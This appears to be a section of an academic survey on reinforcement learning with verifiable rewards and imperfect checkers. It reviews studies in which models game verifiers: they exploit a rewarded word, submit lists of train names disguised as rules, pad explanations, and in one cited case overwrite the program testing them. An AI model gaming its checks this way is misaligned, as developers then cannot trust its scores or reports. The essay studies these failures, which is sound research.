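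*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) argues that human knowledge has always extended across instruments, documents and institutions, so it would be unfair to compare a model working alone with a person who has all of these. A fairer comparison is with a person who has no calculator. That person can still add, just as a pupil in an exam still knows arithmetic without the answer key. Losing access to a check does not by itself destroy a competence in people or models, but it does remove the means of learning about new facts, such as today's exchange rate.

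The pupil may still have advantages over a model. Buckner (2026), in *Chains-of-Thought, Inner Speech, and Artificial Epistemic Agency*, identifies two important differences between people and current AI systems: people have epistemic feelings, such as doubt, and make lasting changes to how they reason. A pupil might feel uneasy about 847, find the mistake and learn not to carry every time. Buckner regards these differences more as research goals than as permanent limits.

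### Can a model supply its own check?

The model that always carries could check 312 + 425 = 847 by subtracting 425 from 847. Correct subtraction gives 422 instead of 312, which exposes the error. But if the model has also learned to always borrow from the tens and hundreds columns, it calculates 7 − 5 = 2, 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 and 8 − 4 − 1 = 3. This gives 312, so the check confirms the wrong answer. The same narrow training could produce both habits, because when a sum needs both carries, subtracting either number from the total needs both borrows.

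Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested how well 37 language models check answers on nine benchmarks. They measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right. If a checker accepts 54 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones, 90% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 30 percentage points. If it accepts 54 right answers and 36 wrong ones, only 60% of the accepted answers are right, so the gain is zero.

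Models gained most when a model from a different family checked their answers, and least when they checked their own. The more a checker's own solutions resembled those it was judging, the more wrong answers it accepted. In two families of Qwen models, reasoning training with the group-relative update made the models accept more of their own wrong answers but improved their checking of other families' answers.

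Models may still be able to correct themselves despite these results. Lu and colleagues suggest that a second check may have added little because the models had already caught the errors they could find. Qwen3 models showed signs of checking their work while solving the problem in 96% of outputs and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for two older families.

A check is independent if it doesn't repeat the model's error, even if the model carries it out. When a model decides to run its own code, its habits of reasoning cannot change the result. But if it also writes the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests.

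### What would count against the view

Reynolds proposes experiments that could show his account to be wrong. One compares medical questions that published guidelines answer with questions that require a new measurement from the patient. If he is right, access to records should mainly help with the first kind, and a measuring instrument with the second. If access to records helped equally with both, that would count against his distinction between the two routes.

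Another experiment would compare two checkers that are equally accurate and have the same information, but differ in how often they repeat the model's errors. Suppose the model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. Each checker answers the same questions, also gets 100 wrong, and objects whenever its answer differs from the model's.

| | Related checker | Unrelated checker |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the model's errors | 80 | 10 |
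| Objects to wrong answers | 20 | 90 |
| Objects to right answers | 20 | 90 |

Reynolds predicts that the checker with less overlap will be more useful for correction. It catches far more errors but also raises more false alarms, so the benefit depends on whether the arrangement can distinguish real errors from false alarms. Lu and colleagues found results consistent with this prediction, but they did not match their checkers for accuracy.

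A simpler explanation is that checks help by supplying relevant information. Reynolds admits that this also predicts the medical result. He therefore proposes a harder test, in which his account must predict how new combinations of tools and tasks will perform, using descriptions fixed in advance. If a simpler account based on information predicts equally well, his account is not a better guide. So far he has tested the method of comparison only on simulated data, so the results cannot show which account is right about real systems.

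The claim that error correction belongs only to the combined system can be tested more directly. It would be false if models could find and repair their own new errors about as well without an outside check as with one.

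## When the checker is wrong, does the model follow the checker or the truth?

A model's behaviour can show whether it follows the checker or the truth only on questions where the checker is wrong. If the answer key mistakenly lists 923 for 347 + 586, a model that adds will still answer 933 and lose the reward, while a model that produces whatever the checker accepts will answer 923.

A model can follow a checker's errors only if they have a pattern it can learn. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, as when a fault reverses one verdict in ten. It is systematic if it depends on something in the question or the answer, as when the answer key misprints one particular total.

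### Random errors and the threshold for learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when a model can learn despite random errors. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. What matters is the difference between them:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

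The algebra is the same as in Wen and colleagues' theorem, with right answers in place of right reasoning. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 answers right. If the checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, the average advantage is +0.84 for right answers and −0.56 for wrong ones. If it instead accepts 50% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, the average advantages are −0.12 and +0.08, and training makes wrong answers more common.

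In the simplest version of the theory, the share of wrong answers to a question, *w*, changes over time as

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where *η* is the size of the training steps and *s* is the standard deviation of the scores. Everything multiplying *J* is positive apart from the minus sign, so wrong answers die out if *J* is above zero and take over if it is below. In theory, a smaller positive *J* only slows learning down. With *J* at 0.5, training needs about twice as many steps to reach the same point.

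Rad and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model that solved about 12.8% of a separate set of programming problems before training. They ran each program against its tests, then reversed some of the verdicts at random.

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *J* | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
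| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Accuracy rose in every run with a positive *J*, even when the checker accepted 70% of wrong programs. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so they do not show whether the noisier ones would eventually have caught up.

These successes do not show that the model preferred being right to being accepted. When errors are random, nothing in an answer indicates whether the checker will misjudge it, so the best way to get accepted is to be right. The last row is better evidence, because there wrong programs passed slightly more often than right ones. A model that had solved one problem in eight ended up solving about one in 600. The reward overrode any preference for working programs that the model had learned from its training text. Part of the drop may have another cause, since Rad and colleagues note that failing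 models can write answers that exceed the length limit and score zero.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a similar tolerance on short Python exercises. In their main experiment, they reversed every verdict in randomly chosen groups of answers. When this happens to 20% of groups, each answer's average advantage is 60% of its correct value (0.8 minus 0.2), so it still has the right sign. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model scored within one percentage point of its score with reliable verdicts, although the uncertainty allows a loss of nearly three points. Performance dropped substantially at 40%.

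Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a question came up, which they say does not model a checker's persistent blind spots. A misprint in an answer key, for example, is the same error every time the question comes up.

### Why the average can hide a repeated error

In a hypothetical programming task, a model writes 100 programs. Ten are right, 30 share a bug that the tests never catch, and the other 60 fail the tests. The tests accept every right program and a third of the wrong ones, so *J* is 0.67 and learning should succeed.

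At first it does. Right programs and programs with the hidden bug both have an advantage of +1.22, while programs that fail the tests have −0.82, so the failing programs gradually disappear. If the two accepted kinds keep their proportions, the model ends up writing 25 right programs for every 75 with the hidden bug. The tests then accept every program the model writes, so *J* is zero and learning stops. Accuracy has risen from 10% to 25% and will rise no further because, as Moya and colleagues stress, the reward does not distinguish one accepted answer from another.

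The theory's assumption of steady error rates fails here. The tests are the same, but their false-positive rate has risen from 33% to 100% because the model now writes different programs. Rad and colleagues' equations allow error rates to change, but their experiments kept the rates fixed.

Suppose this task is one of 100, and the tests for the other 99 make no mistakes. If the model also starts with ten right programs out of 100 on each of the others, the tests wrongly accept 30 of 9,000 wrong programs overall. The false-positive rate is 0.3% and *J* is 0.997. Three quarters of the accepted programs on this one task are wrong throughout training, but a developer who measured only the average would conclude that the tests were nearly perfect.

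### A checker that rewards a word

Egashira and colleagues planted systematic errors in the checker. They trained models with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In some runs, an otherwise exact checker also accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy was 85.6% with the exact checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

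The model rewarded for saying "Certainly!" mostly opened with the word and then did the sum properly. It stopped improving because its answers were already getting the full reward. The model rewarded for saying "python" began writing text that looked like a program, followed by an invented result. For the sum above, it gave −33.0534. Both models learned to use the rewarded word, but only the "python" model lost its ability to do arithmetic.

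Systematic rejections did less damage. When a checker rejected correct answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese but still got the sums right.

The checker's initial error rate did not reliably predict the outcome. Performance collapsed when a checker accepted near misses that lay unevenly around the right answer. A checker that accepted them evenly on both sides made more errors, yet performance only levelled off below the level reached with an exact checker. A better predictor is how much extra reward an exploitable feature brings, multiplied by how often the model already produces it. According to Gupta and Joshi, a word that brought the reward only half the time was not worth exploiting, and the model did not exploit it.

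Faults in real checkers are more likely to resemble the planted word than a random reversal, because a program with a bug makes the same mistake whenever the same conditions arise. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote deliberately faulty checkers, including one for mathematics that accepted an answer if the first number in it was right. In 94 of 100 trials, a search through a fixed set of answer templates took at most two attempts to find a wrong answer that this checker accepted. The templates included such answers by design, so the figure shows how quickly a search can find a fault that its templates cover, not how often real checkers have one.

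### Rules and lists of names

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) looked for exploitation in finished models. In each task, the model is given descriptions of trains, told which go east and which go west, and asked for a general rule that explains the difference. In the smallest example, which has two trains, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. A suitable rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car.

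The usual way to check an answer is to apply it to the trains and see whether it gives the right directions. This check has to allow for many rules, because logically equivalent rules can look quite different. But it also accepts an answer that contains no rule and simply states that train0 goes east and train1 goes west, because every direction is right.

Helff and colleagues detect these lists by renaming the trains and cars, then checking the same answer again. Train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, but the cars' colours stay the same.

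| Answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train goes east if it has a red car | Right about both trains | Right about both trains |
| Train0 goes east and train1 goes west | Right about both trains | Fails, because neither name exists |

An answer that passes the first check but fails the second is a shortcut. The test needs only the model's final answer, so it works on commercial models whose internal workings are secret. It resembles changing 586 to 512 to see whether a model can really add, except that this test changes only irrelevant facts.

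Helff and colleagues gave 1,000 tasks at four levels of difficulty to 14 models, one of them at three settings of reasoning effort. These are some of the results:

| Model | Trained with RLVR | Hardest 250 tasks solved with a real rule | Shortcuts on all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumably | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | Presumably | 44% | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | Presumably | 23% | 32 |
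| GPT-5-mini, low effort | Presumably | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | Presumably | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 2% | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | No | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | Presumably not | 2% | 0 |

(The paper's breakdown by difficulty gives 83 shortcuts for GPT-5-mini at high effort, one fewer than its text.)

None of the models without RLVR used any shortcuts, even though they failed most of the hardest tasks and could easily have listed names instead. This suggests that RLVR encourages shortcuts, but the comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI does not disclose how it trained its models, so Helff and colleagues presumed which ones had received RLVR. Most of the models without RLVR also wrote relatively little before answering, and GPT-5-mini used no shortcuts at low effort, so short reasoning may explain some of the difference. Two OLMo models known to have received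 RLVR, including the 32B model in the table, used no shortcuts either.

At higher effort, GPT-5-mini found more real rules but also submitted more lists in place of rules. On the hardest 250 tasks at high effort, it found about 110 real rules and submitted 59 lists. The lists cluster where rules are hard to find, which suggests that the model falls back on them when it fails to find a rule. A reward for accepted answers gives no credit for admitting failure, and the same incentive encourages bluffing. Some of the lists were disguised as rules. GPT-5 once wrote that a train goes east if it has one of the following cars, and then named the individual cars.

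The better evidence that training can cause a model to follow a wrong checker comes from two training runs by Helff and colleagues. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and differed only in the checker, which used the original names in one run and new names in the other. In the run with the original names, the model's scores under both checkers rose together until about step 250. Its score under the original names then kept climbing, while its score under the new names levelled off. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a ten-point scale. In the run with new names, the gap stayed near zero.

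In the first half of the faulty run, the model learned to find better rules for 250 steps even though the checker accepted lists, which supports the competence view. The second half supports the checker-satisfaction view, because once lists became common, the reward no longer favoured rules and the model stopped improving at finding them. It kept its earlier gains, so this is not reward hacking in the strict sense, although Helff and colleagues call it that.

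The experiment covers one kind of puzzle and one model size, with a single run for each checker. The renaming test would also miss a list that described each eastbound train by its particular combination of colours and lengths instead of by name, even though such a list explains nothing. The near-zero gap in the second run shows that the model did not rely on names, but not that all its rules were general.

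Arunkumar and colleagues found a case in which true performance did fall. Their 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked a request by citing the features of the request that mattered. One faulty checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones. After 150 steps of training against it, the model's explanations averaged 0.940 on that checker, while their true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one late example citing eight features when three were enough. Training on the true score instead raised that score to 0.871.

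### What happens with real tests

Egashira and colleagues planted errors, and Arunkumar and colleagues deliberately built faulty checkers. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, instead studied the effects of faults already in a test suite that people use for training. The suite belongs to MBPP, the set of short Python exercises that Plesner and colleagues also used, and has about three tests per exercise. A later project wrote about 105 more tests per exercise.

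Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 exercises, one rewarded for passing the original tests and the other for passing the additional ones. Zhang trained each version five times, with different random seeds, for 400 steps per run. Before the main runs, Zhang registered the comparison and the threshold for harm, a difference of 1.5 percentage points on exercises outside the training set.

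The version trained on the additional tests finished 0.20 points ahead, with an estimated upper bound of 0.75 points on its lead. The faulty tests therefore did little or no measurable harm to the model's performance on new problems. But they inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, so a developer judging the model by its reward would have overestimated it.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests and failed the additional ones. Only 47.57% contained real bugs (uncertainty range 36% to 61%). The other failures were mostly due to time limits or to faults in the additional tests, which rejected correct code or used inputs that the exercise had ruled out. The model did receive reward for a substantial number of wrong programs, but treating every disagreement between the two sets of tests as a model error would have roughly doubled that number.

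Training does not seem to have taught the model these bugs. Programs that passed only the original tests made up about 15% of the rewarded programs at both the start and the end of training. Zhang also sampled new programs from three untrained models and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. For nine of the 11 most persistent errors, these programs produced the typical wrong output at least as often as the trained models' programs did. On the exercise that produced the most errors, all 55 programs with real bugs were different, so the model was not repeating one trick. The programs looked like real attempts at the exercises, with mistakes that the original tests missed.

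In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the additional tests, so all the positive advantage went to programs that failed those tests. Still, the share of such programs did not grow. Zhang again found no growth in 800-step runs with two other small models, although only one of the two comparisons was sensitive enough to detect a modest rise.

How little these models learned limits what the result can show. Over 400 steps, both versions improved by less than three points on new MBPP exercises, so a difference of 1.5 points would have been more than half the total gain. A model that barely improves at a task may also have little chance to find the faults in its checker. Zhang limits the claim to models of this size, short exercises and runs of this length.

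### Is exploitation learned or inherited?

Helff and colleagues conclude that training against a faulty checker can create shortcuts, while Zhang concludes that it selects errors the model already made. These conclusions differ less than they seem to, because RLVR can strengthen a shortcut only if the model already produces it occasionally. The researchers disagree on whether the shortcut then makes up a growing share of the accepted answers.

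| Study | Size of trained models | What the checker wrongly accepted | Did the error spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | 4–9 billion | Mostly random wrong programs | No, at low rates |
| Rad and colleagues | 3 billion | Random wrong programs | Only when they passed more often than right ones |
| Egashira and colleagues | 1.7 and 7 billion | A word or a near miss, on every question | Yes |
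| Helff and colleagues | 7 billion | Lists of names, on every task | Yes, after about 250 steps |
| Zhang | 1–1.5 billion | Particular wrong programs, on particular tasks | No |

The difference between random and systematic errors explains the first two rows, but Zhang's errors were systematic and did not spread. Model size doesn't explain the results either. Egashira and colleagues' smaller model was almost as small as Zhang's, and among OpenAI's models the smallest used the most shortcuts. Training duration probably matters, since OLMo-3.1 differs from OLMo-3 mainly in having had more RLVR, and at the 32-billion size only OLMo-3.1 used shortcuts. But Zhang saw no growth at 800 steps, whereas Helff and colleagues saw it at 250. These numbers are only roughly comparable because the amount of training per step differs between experiments.

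Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, propose that whether a model follows the checker or the truth depends on the number of questions on which the checker accepts the same error. The model uses one network to answer all the questions, so making an answer more likely on one question tends to make it more likely on others.

Suppose that the checker accepts 60% of a model's answers to each of 100 questions. A wrong answer that passes stands 0.4 above the average score, and one that fails stands 0.6 below it. If 80 of the questions accept a particular wrong answer and 20 reject it, the total push is 80 × 0.4 − 20 × 0.6 = +20, and the error spreads. If only five accept it, the total is 5 × 0.4 − 95 × 0.6 = −55, and the error recedes, even on the questions that reward it. In general, an error spreads when the share of questions that accept it, *u*, exceeds the average acceptance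 rate, *V*:

$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

The threshold rises as the model improves. Once the checker accepts 90% of answers, the error that passes on 80 questions has a total of −10 and starts to become less common. This simple version assumes that the model gives the wrong answer equally often on every question and that each question influences the others equally. Li and colleagues say other effects in their network are about as large.

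One experiment tested whether a wrong answer spreads more when the checker accepts it for many questions, using a tiny network that learned the 64 products from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. The checker accepted the right product and one wrong answer for each question, so its error rate was the same in every run. In some runs each question had its own wrong answer, and in others many questions shared one. With the group-relative update, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell by 10 percentage points when no questions shared a wrong answer, and rose by 66 points when all of them did. When each question had its own copy of the network, so that learning could not carry over between questions, sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference. With very large training steps, even a wrong answer that the checker accepted for only one question could spread.

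On this account, a single misprint in a long answer key is fairly harmless to a model that uses one procedure for every sum. Any change to the procedure that produced 923 would probably lose the model rewards on other sums. The rule of always carrying is more dangerous if every training sum needs both carries, because no training question penalizes it. Lists of train names are like that rule, since Helff and colleagues' first checker accepted them on every task.

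Li and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the contrast between Zhang's results and an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, in which models could overwrite the program that tested them. That trick works on every task. Gupta and Joshi report that six models were first trained on examples, only 1.2% of which contained the trick. In two of the six, RLVR amplified the trick they had learned from the examples. They began using it within 100 steps of RLVR, and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models that had not seen the examples discovered the trick on their own.

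The explanation does not fit Zhang's results perfectly. It predicts that errors confined to single tasks will become rarer, but Zhang found that they mostly persisted. No one has measured how far errors carry over between tasks in a full-sized language model, so Li and colleagues offer their account of the earlier studies as a hypothesis.

An experiment on a small network compared two ways of repairing a checker, both of which removed the same number of accepted errors. One repair stopped the checker from accepting a wrong answer that all the questions shared, and the other stopped it from accepting wrong answers that were each specific to one question. After further training, the first repair left the model 8 percentage points more accurate than the second, and 38 points more accurate when the training steps were larger. The reward was at least 97% in every case, so it did not show which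 checker still had the more damaging fault.

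## Do right answers come from right reasoning?

A checker that never accepts a wrong answer can still reward bad reasoning, because most checkers look only at the final answer. On competence accounts of knowledge such as Sosa's, a right answer counts as knowledge only if it is right because of the thinker's ability, which excludes lucky guesses and errors that cancel out. Wen and colleagues give an example from Qwen2.5-32B before RLVR. In an AIME problem, a rhombus has its corners on a hyperbola, and the task is to find the largest number that is less than the square of one diagonal for every such rhombus. The model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced the point where the diagonals cross, but still reached the correct answer, 480.

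That attempt would get full marks against an answer key. Measuring whether RLVR makes such attempts rarer is therefore harder than measuring whether it makes right answers more common.

### What many attempts reveal

Most scores give a model one attempt at each problem. A measure called pass@k gives it *k* attempts and counts the problem as solved if at least one of them succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

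$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Training can raise a model's score when it gets one attempt at each problem but lower its score when it gets many. For example, RLVR might make a model much better at problem A but eliminate the rare successes on problem B that repeated attempts would have produced.

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
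| Before RLVR | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RLVR-trained models with their base models (the same models before RLVR) in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of training questions solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

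Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". On this reading, RLVR makes a model choose good solutions more often but doesn't teach it new ones. The base model could also solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that its trained version solved. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning traces beat its base model at every number of attempts.

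They also found that a base model assigned a high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests that the base model could have written them itself. This evidence is weaker because it covers only two problems and the measure averages over all the tokens in an answer, which could hide a few decisive tokens that the base model would rarely choose.

A model can also guess the right answer. AIME answers run only from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of producing the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the traces behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one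 unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model.

### Counting only sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues, who also proved the theorem about correct reasoning, think guessing still distorts pass@k on hard problems, so they counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that other researchers trained with RLVR on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

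With enough attempts, the base model caught up with the trained model on final answers, as Yue and colleagues had found. But when the reasoning also had to be sound, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. On two easier benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model could also reach sound solutions with enough attempts. RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues offer two plausible but untested explanations: the easier problems may have been in the base model's training text, and Minerva's physics questions may differ too much from the training problems.

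The result depends on another model's judgement, because there were too many traces for people to read. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B judged each trace three times, and Wen and colleagues report results for requiring at least one, most or all of the verdicts to be favourable to accept a trace's reasoning. They also read traces from cases where a model occasionally got the right answer but the judge rejected all its reasoning, and they agreed with the judge about the errors.

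These checks help, but three verdicts from one model can all contain the same mistake, and reading the rejected traces would not reveal flawed ones that the judge accepted. The judge's instructions also list missing steps as errors, so the judge may have penalized the base model for brief but sound solutions.

Another of their experiments depends less on the judge. They trained fresh copies of the base model to imitate traces from different stages of RLVR. Copies trained on traces from later stages were more accurate, and those trained on the finished model's traces were about as accurate as the finished model. Even the traces in which the judge had found errors became better training data as RLVR progressed. This suggests that the reasoning had improved, although the copies might also have benefited from the traces' length or style.

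The improvement was incomplete. On training questions that the model had learned to answer correctly almost every time, typically only about 70% of the correct answers had sound reasoning. The reward could do little to correct the reasoning in the other 30%, because when the checker accepts every answer in a group, every answer's advantage is zero.

In programming, where a correct answer is much harder to guess, Wen and colleagues used ordinary pass@k. One RLVR-trained model, AceReason-Nemotron-7B, stayed ahead of its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, at up to 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the opposite with other programming models, so the outcome seems to depend on how developers train the model. The starting model matters too. In mathematics, RLVR brought no clear gain at large *k* to a model that had already learned from a stronger model's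 traces, even when the scoring took the reasoning into account.

### Does the answer depend on the trace?

A sound reasoning trace may still play no part in producing the answer. A model could arrive at 933 before writing anything and then produce a textbook explanation of carrying. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) develops two measures to examine this.

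The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), tests whether the answer depends on the trace. The experimenters cut the trace off after *k* tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability *p*<sub>k</sub> that it gives the same answer as before. They compare this with the probability *p*<sub>T</sub> after the full trace of *T* tokens, and average over all the places where they could cut:

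$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} D(p_k, p_T)$$

Here *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. The model's CIR is zero if its probability of answering 933 is 95% from before it starts its trace until after it finishes, and high if that probability stays at 5% until the last line.

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader can recover the answer from the trace alone. Yu and colleagues remove the answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. A trace containing only "add the columns and carry where necessary" would probably score 0. The test is lenient, since a trace can pass with steps missing.

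Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks, many of them puzzles or symbol manipulation. CIR fell on 19 tasks, SR fell on 17, and CIR ended below 0.1 on 18. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On a geometry task, the traces began to include specific calculations that led to the answer. On a task that involved rotating and cropping grids of numbers, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to vague plans.

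They then trained the model to answer immediately, without writing a reasoning trace. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this worked at least as well as training with a trace, and final accuracy was about 5 points higher on average. On tasks where either measure had ended high, training with a trace did better by about 18 points.

Two remedies raised both CIR and SR. The first was to show the model a few traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, before RLVR. On eight tasks where both measures had been near zero, 64 such traces raised final CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4 and SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65. With enough traces, accuracy rose too. The second was to add CIR or SR to the reward, which didn't lower accuracy. A reward for SR is another checker that a model could exploit, for instance by repeating the question in its trace. Yu and colleagues tested for this by removing paraphrases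 of the question, and the gains remained.

### Unused traces and ignored evidence

A model can reach its answer competently even when it doesn't use its trace. Someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can say so at once, without relying on the explanation they could give afterwards. A language model also does a lot of calculation inside its network before it writes a token. If that calculation adds the columns and carries correctly, the answer is right because the model can add, whatever the trace contains. Yu and colleagues' models that answered immediately must have relied on something in the network, but a low CIR doesn't show whether it was a general procedure or a shortcut. To find out, researchers have to change the question, as in the renaming test with trains, or look inside the network.

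An answer can also depend on a trace that is wrong. In the rhombus problem, the model seems to have reached 480 by falsely assuming that the shape was a square.

Ignoring evidence is harder to justify when a model has to look up the facts. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) studied models that had learned to use a search engine through rewards for correct final answers. A judge model assessed whether each step of reasoning made proper use of the search results just before it. On a set of factual questions called NQ, two versions of a model named Search-R1 were about equally accurate, at 48.0% and 48.8%, but the second made much less use of what it found, scoring 0.241 against 0.685 for the first. When Zhou and colleagues also rewarded reasoning that followed the evidence, both the reasoning and the accuracy improved.

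A model that does not use its search results may still produce the right answer from its training text, but its answers do not track the truth about anything more recent.

### Rewards from a coin toss

RLVR can also improve a model's score when the reward contains no information about the right answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used five different rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. The model got 49.4% of MATH-500 right before training.

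| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. But the effect depended on the model, and Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse when the rewards were unrelated to correctness.

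Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote its reasoning as Python code, although it had no way to run the code. Before training, it did so in 65% of its answers, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more, even with random rewards. This increase can explain only part of the gain in accuracy. If the two success rates had stayed the same, writing code in every answer would have raised accuracy by 11.5 points, to 60.9%, but the actual gain was 21.4 points.

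Rewards assigned by coin toss push each answer up about as often as down, but they tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to the cap on how much an update can gain from changing a token's probability. Suppose the cap takes effect once the probability has moved by 20% of its value in either direction. For a token with a probability of 2%, upward pushes stop at 2.4% and downward pushes at 1.6%. For a token with a probability of 90%, downward pushes stop at 72%, but upward pushes never reach the cap, which would be at 108%.

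Other researchers suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved performance, random rewards gave unstable results, and rewarding incorrect answers made performance collapse.

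Neither explanation has settled the matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's outputs are. It also argues that its training problems were not in Qwen2.5-Math's training text, but the test problems may have been. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that rewards unrelated to correctness also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle. The model almost never wrote code on those puzzles, so the habit of writing code cannot fully explain why such rewards help.

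*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens and rewarded its responses by coin toss. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Apparently, the instruction could prompt useful behaviour that the model already had, and some of the random updates then reinforced it.

On any of these explanations, the gains came from what the model had already learned from text, since a coin toss contains no information about mathematics. A higher score on an old benchmark therefore doesn't show that the model learned anything from the checker. But correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, which was too recent to be in any of the models' training text. The other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

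### Old abilities and new ones

Some of the best evidence that RLVR draws out existing abilities comes from mixing two models. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions to 120 AIME problems. Whenever the model and its RLVR-trained version preferred different next tokens, the researchers used the trained version's token. This happened at about 4% of positions.

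| Method | Accuracy with one attempt | Share of RLVR's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| Base model with the trained model's token at about 4% of positions | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| RLVR-trained model alone | 19.32% | 100% |

The trained model always opened with "Alright", and starting with that word alone gave the base model a third of the improvement, which is hard to describe as a new mathematical ability. The remaining choices are less trivial. Solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% of them is about 250 choices per solution. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce the effect of these choices by inserting words such as "Wait" according to fixed rules, or by using the base model's own preferred token in the same places. The base model could write most of a good solution, but RLVR had taught the trained model which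 token to choose where the two differed.

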